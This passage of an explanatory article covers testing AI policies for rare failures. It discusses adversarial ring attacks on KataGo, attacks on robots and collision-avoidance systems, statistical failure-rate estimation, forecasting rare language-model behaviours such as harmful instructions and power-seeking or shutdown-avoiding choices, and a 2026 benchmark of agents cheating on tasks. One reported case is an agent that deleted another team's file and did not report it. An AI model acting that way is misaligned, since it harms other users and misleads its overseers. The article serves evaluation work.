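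People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have since used the attack against several strong programs besides KataGo.

### What retraining fixed

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won again.

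Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first of the other two alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patches, with a transformer to see whether the type of network caused the weakness. The table includes the May 2023 result from Wang and colleagues.

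| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
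| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The amount of search differs between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't capture a stone in return because the rules forbid repeating a position. The researchers found this attack using only 6% as much compute as KataGo's training took.

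Retraining did fix the failures it covered. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. Retraining also made some new attacks less effective at high levels of search. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, reports that the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% at 65,536 visits.

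But retraining did not teach KataGo to handle ring-shaped groups in general. To a person, the variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains that there are combinatorially many ring positions. An attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning from self-play causes the weakness, because the transformer had it too.

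A defender could train against many more attacks, but finding them takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Testing a repaired policy also requires a new search for attacks, which here means training a new attacker against it.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attacking and defending agents took turns revising their methods on a humanoid robot. Without a defence, attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal in 30 of 40 episodes. With defences in place against those successful attacks, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 episodes. One later attack falsified the robot's reported progress slowly enough to stay under the defender's speed limit.

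The defences may also have caused failures. The other ten attacks had been harmless without a defence, but the robot reached its goal in only 14 of 30 episodes that combined one of these attacks with a defence. It always succeeded when a defence ran with no attack, so testing the defences alone would not have revealed these failures.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately confused way. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports this but gives no win rates or program versions, so the remark is weak evidence about how well the newest networks resist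 the attack.

### When unlikely conditions matter

The rarity of unusual flying or strange Go play is a good defense of a policy only if chance determines the conditions it faces. Suppose a policy always fails under a condition that arises by chance once in ten million episodes. The developer can expect one such failure per ten million episodes and weigh it against the drawbacks of a repair. For example, ACAS X could give instructions earlier to guard against sudden dives, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts.

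This calculation requires a good estimate of how often the condition arises in use, which may differ greatly from how often it arose in training. The coin was never in the middle of a CoinRun training level, but a designer could put it there in every new level.

A failure that is rare in ordinary use can still be common when an attacker causes it deliberately. Players had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited its weakness before they did. If the losing positions arose by chance in one game in a million, KataGo would almost never lose this way in ordinary play, but an opponent who sets them up deliberately can win most games. The developer needs to know how hard an attack is to find, what access it requires, whether others can copy it and how much harm it can do.

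Some systems face both chance events and deliberate attacks. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) covers the vulnerabilities of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system now in operation, and ACAS X, the next generation. An attacker could cause repeated false alerts, which can lead crews to switch off a system's instructions and so remove the last protection against a collision. A model based on radar records of ordinary flights can't estimate how likely such an attack is, so testers need to test for attacks separately, without discounting conditions that would rarely arise by chance.

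## Estimating the failure rate and deciding on deployment

Failure searches and stress tests find inputs on which a policy fails, but they don't measure its failure rate, which is the share of episodes that fail when each kind of input comes up as often as it will in use.

### Ruling out a failure rate with random tests

If a policy fails in a fraction e of episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in n random episodes is (1 − e)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/e. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 random episodes without a failure.

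Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/e rule, it needs about 300 million test miles without a crash to show that a car meets this standard.

The test has to be longer if the tester wants to allow for a few failures.

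| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Episodes needed for e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/e | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/e | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/e | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/e | 10,500 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting, because moving down a row after each failure gives the policy extra chances to pass. The shortest test often rejects good policies. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes is ten times better than this example requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 episodes.

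Each episode should also use a new input. Suppose a policy fails completely on one input in 1,000 and always succeeds on the rest. A tester who runs 1,000 random inputs three times each has a 37% chance of missing every failing input, compared with 5% for 3,000 different inputs run once each.

### Testing hard inputs more often

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and the policy fails on them 10% of the time, but never fails on the others. Its failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 random episodes, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

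Importance sampling tests the hard inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. If half of the 1,000 episodes use hard inputs, the tester can expect about 50 failures. Hard inputs make up 50% of the test but only 1% of use, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted total is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and dividing by 1,000 episodes gives the correct rate of 0.001. In general,

estimated failure rate = (1 / number of episodes) × the sum, over failed episodes, of (input's share of use / input's share of the test).

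The standard error of this estimate is about 0.00014, compared with 0.001 for 1,000 random episodes. Random testing would need more than 50,000 episodes to be as precise.

The method is less reliable if the tester is wrong about which inputs are hard. Suppose the policy always fails on one in 1,000 of the supposedly easy inputs, so the true failure rate is about 0.002. There is a 61% chance that the 500 episodes on easy inputs will miss all of these failures, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. If exactly one turns up, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.003. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer usually runs the test only once. If the tester leaves out the easy inputs, the estimate will be too low even on average.

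### Learning which inputs are hard from weaker policies

Uesato and colleagues used a failure predictor to decide which inputs to test more often. They couldn't train the predictor on the finished policy's episodes because too few of them were failures. One of their policies was trained for 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After training, the humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three falls.

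They trained the predictor on the training log instead, because earlier versions of the policy failed much more often. The predictor receives the episode's starting conditions and when in training it took place. If the algorithm added random actions for exploration, the predictor also receives the amount of randomness.

To search for a failure, they draw many random inputs, run the policy on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat with new inputs until it fails. To estimate the failure rate, they use this sampling rule, where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure on input x:

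1. Draw a random input x, with each kind of input as common as in use.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw another.
3. Run the policy on the accepted input. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a total.
4. After the last episode, divide the total by the number of episodes.
5. Multiply the result by the average of √f(x) over a large random set of inputs.

The last step takes little compute because it doesn't require running the policy. Uesato and colleagues prove that accepting inputs in proportion to the square root of their predicted failure probability gives the most precise estimate when the predictor is exact. An input with a predicted failure probability of 0.16 is then four times as likely to be accepted as one with 0.01, rather than 16 times.

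The estimate is also correct on average when the predictor is inexact, as long as f(x) is above zero wherever the policy can fail. In the earlier example, suppose the predictor gives the hard inputs 0.25 instead of 0.1 and the rest 0.0025 instead of 0. The acceptance probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.05, and their average over all inputs is 0.0545. About 92 of 1,000 episodes use hard inputs, and on average 9.2 of those fail. Each failure adds 2 to the total, so the estimate is 18.4/1,000 × 0.0545, which is again 0.001.

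Uesato and colleagues tested five policies on each of two simulated tasks. The search figures below are medians over the five policies. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Input | shape of the track | starting pose |
| Failure | hitting a wall | falling over |
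| Random episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Search speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Random episodes to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The gains are smaller for estimation than for search because a search has to find only one failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind. Guided search also reduces testing time by less than it reduces the number of episodes. On the humanoid task, random testing takes 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search takes six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

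The researchers also compared 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor quickly exposed the weak policies and let the researchers choose one that was more than three times as reliable. When a developer is choosing among seeds or checkpoints, finding many policies with no observed failures may only mean that the test was too short.

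### Do weaker versions fail in the same ways?

The predictor is useful only if earlier versions of the policy fail in ways related to how the final one fails. Uesato and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the probability of failure is the difficulty of the input multiplied by the weakness of the policy. In that case, if an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the log contains 100 times as many failures that show which inputs are difficult. An error in the estimated weakness of the final policy does no harm, because it changes every prediction by the same factor.

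Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Later experiments only partly support the assumption that they are similar. Lin and colleagues found clusters of failures across different algorithms, which suggests that some regions are hard at every stage of training. But when Xu and colleagues reran the final parking policy, it also failed on inputs that its training log listed as successes, and a predictor trained on that log would tend to rate those inputs as safe. Problems that a language model learns to solve and later becomes unable to solve could mislead a predictor in the same way.

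As a precaution, a tester can run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. It doesn't help with failures that are very rare and unlike the earlier ones, since neither kind of test is likely to find them.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Language models need a different approach because they receive so many prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. Even a well-chosen test set may not contain the prompts that cause failures.

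Their method measures the probability that each prompt produces a specified bad answer, even if that answer never appears in the test. If success means avoiding that answer, this probability is 1 − p in the success table. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

Let L be minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so a lower L means a more likely failure. Among the riskiest prompts, L tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test on 1,000 prompts and the rest are forecasts.

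| Number of prompts | L for the riskiest prompt | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure. But the trend suggests that at least one prompt in the first million will fail more than a third of the time.

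Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close.

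A tenfold error is large, but the forecasts were better than those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the riskiest prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

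Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one exact answer, which testers can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. If many different answers count as failures, testers have to sample repeatedly. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt in a smaller experiment, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in deployment. It also extrapolates from the highest failure probabilities in the test set, so it needs inputs on which the policy fails only some of the time. A deterministic policy like those on Dash's grid has a failure probability of either 0 or 1 on each input. If it succeeds on all 1,000 test inputs, the ten highest failure probabilities are all zero and there is no trend to extrapolate, even if the policy is certain to fail on the next input.

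### A deployment rule with three parts

An accurate failure rate is still an average over inputs, so it can't be the only condition for deployment. A developer can require all of the following:

1. The mean success rate reaches a set level, with each class of input weighted by how often it occurs in use.
2. The success rate in every class reaches a floor, however rare the class is.
3. The upper bound on the rate of severe failures stays below a set limit.

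The table applies this rule to three invented policies. None failed severely in testing, so the last row comes from the 3/e rule. Policies A and B were each tested on 4,000 random episodes, and policy C was tested on 1,000.

| | Requirement | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | at least 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Success rate in the worst class | at least 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
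| Upper bound on severe failures | at most 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.00075 | 0.003 |

Only policy B passes, although it has the lowest mean. Policy A fails too often in one class. Policy C may be safe enough, but the developer needs at least another 2,000 episodes to show it.

To apply the floor, the developer should choose the classes before the test, using features that earlier failures had in common, such as subject, length or starting position. Each class needs enough episodes of its own. It takes 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is above 90%, and 299 to show that it is above 99%. With many classes, a good policy can fail by chance. A policy with a 95% chance of passing in each of 20 independent classes has only a 36% chance of passing in all of them. Running more episodes per class reduces this problem.

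A floor of 90% still allows a policy to fail completely on up to a tenth of the inputs in a class. When a tester confirms such a failure and can describe the inputs that cause it, those inputs should become a class of their own.

The limit on severe failures should depend on how often people will use the policy. At 10,000 episodes a day, a failure rate of 0.001 means ten severe failures a day. If the developer can accept only one a year, the limit is about one in 3.65 million episodes, and checking it by random testing would take about 11 million episodes without a failure. The developer then needs importance sampling or a less ambitious deployment.

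### Repairing, restricting or handing over

A developer can respond to policy A's weak class by retraining. Retesting the original failing inputs shows whether the policy now handles them, but it may have learned them individually. Uesato and colleagues reran all the starting poses from which their humanoid had fallen during training. One of the five policies no longer fell from any of them but still fell from other poses, just as the retrained KataGo still lost to new attacks.

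A retest therefore needs the inputs that caused the old failures, new inputs from the same class, and new random inputs from all classes. The random inputs can show whether the repair caused failures elsewhere. Earlier episodes without a severe failure don't count towards the retrained policy's upper bound.

Retesting after each new version makes a bad policy more likely to pass by luck. If ten versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, e, each has a 5% chance of passing, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A developer who plans for up to ten versions can lower this 40% to about 5% by making each test strict enough that such a version has only a 0.5% chance of passing. Each test then requires about 5.3/e episodes without a failure, instead of 3/e.

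Instead of repairing policy A, the developer could restrict its use. If the weak class makes up 1% of inputs, excluding it raises the mean from 0.985 to 0.991. This works only if someone can recognise the class before the episode starts. A delivery company can keep a robot off streets with tram lines, but a developer can't easily stop people from typing a certain kind of prompt.

Another option is to detect those inputs automatically and hand them to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler system. Suppose a policy always fails on 1% of inputs and succeeds on the rest. A detector catches 90% of the bad inputs but also flags 2% of the good ones. If the fallback always succeeds, the failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1%. But the fallback handles 2.9% of all inputs, and the policy would have succeeded on more than two thirds of those. The developer also has to test the fallback on the inputs it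 will receive, because they may be hard for it too.

Some robots can already ask for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures whether the model directing a robot can predict if a task is possible and ask a person to step in when it is uncertain. Asking can help with failures the model anticipates, but a policy can also be confident and wrong, as KataGo was when it lost to the ring attack.

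### Published figures from 2026

A company that buys a model often has only published test results, which rarely cover all three parts of the rule. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The headline score is the mean over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

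The mean failure rate limits the number of scenarios in which an agent can fail every time. If an agent always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, its mean cheating rate is 4%.

| Model | Mean cheating rate | Highest possible rate in one scenario | Most scenarios in which it could cheat every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 20% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 100% | 1 |
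| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 100% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 100% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 100% | 15 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score is too low for it to have cheated every time in any scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 may have cheated occasionally in many scenarios or every time in one, and the two patterns would call for different precautions. Its confidence interval, from 1.2% to 7.8%, doesn't show which pattern occurred because it describes the uncertainty in the mean.

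According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes the results for each environment. A buyer should look at the environments closest to the intended use, although an average for one environment can still combine several scenarios. The true rates may be higher than the measured ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates in its tests as lower bounds because the model that checks for cheating can miss cases.

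Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, has a headline figure of 96%. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the task took.

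A reader can't tell how precise a 96% success rate is without knowing the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 82%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate is unlikely to be much below 95%. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the failures were scattered or whether one type of bracket failed every time. If one type always fails, a factory could have a person handle those brackets.

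The laboratory results cover more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, 93% for closing a toolbox, 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and 40% for folding trousers. A buyer who needs a robot to fold trousers learns much more from these rates than from the 96%. But each rate is still an average over attempts, so the 40% could hide some pairs that the robot never folds successfully.

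*Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, also reports success rates by location for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2: 76.3% for picking objects up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. The average is 63.5%, which would pass a requirement of 60% even though the robot fails more than half the time when picking objects up from the floor. Requiring at least 50% at each location would reveal the problem.

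### What a finite test can establish

A finite test can prove that a policy never fails only if it covers every possible input and nothing is random, as on Dash's grid. After n random episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

For many uses, a developer needs evidence that failures will be rare enough given the harm they cause, rather than proof that they are impossible. Preferably, they should also be rarer than the failures of the person or system that does the job now. If one failure in 1,000 episodes is acceptable, 3,000 random test episodes without a failure are good evidence that the policy meets that limit, provided the test inputs resemble those in use.

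Testing isn't enough when even one failure would be intolerable and the policy will run more often than anyone can test it. The developer then has to add a safeguard that works when the policy fails, such as a physical barrier between a robot and people, or restrict the policy to a set of inputs small enough to test completely. The 3/n bound also doesn't hold when attackers choose inputs to make the policy fail.

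If a limited number of failures is acceptable, a developer can start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence accumulates. After 3,000 episodes without a severe failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001, so 1,000 uses should cause at most about one severe failure on average. If none of those uses fails severely, the bound falls to 0.00075, and after 30,000 episodes without a severe failure it is 0.0001. This works only if someone checks the outcomes, and the count must restart when the developer changes the policy or opens it to a new kind of input. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest failure probability among the prompts that users send, since it can rise before a failure occurs.
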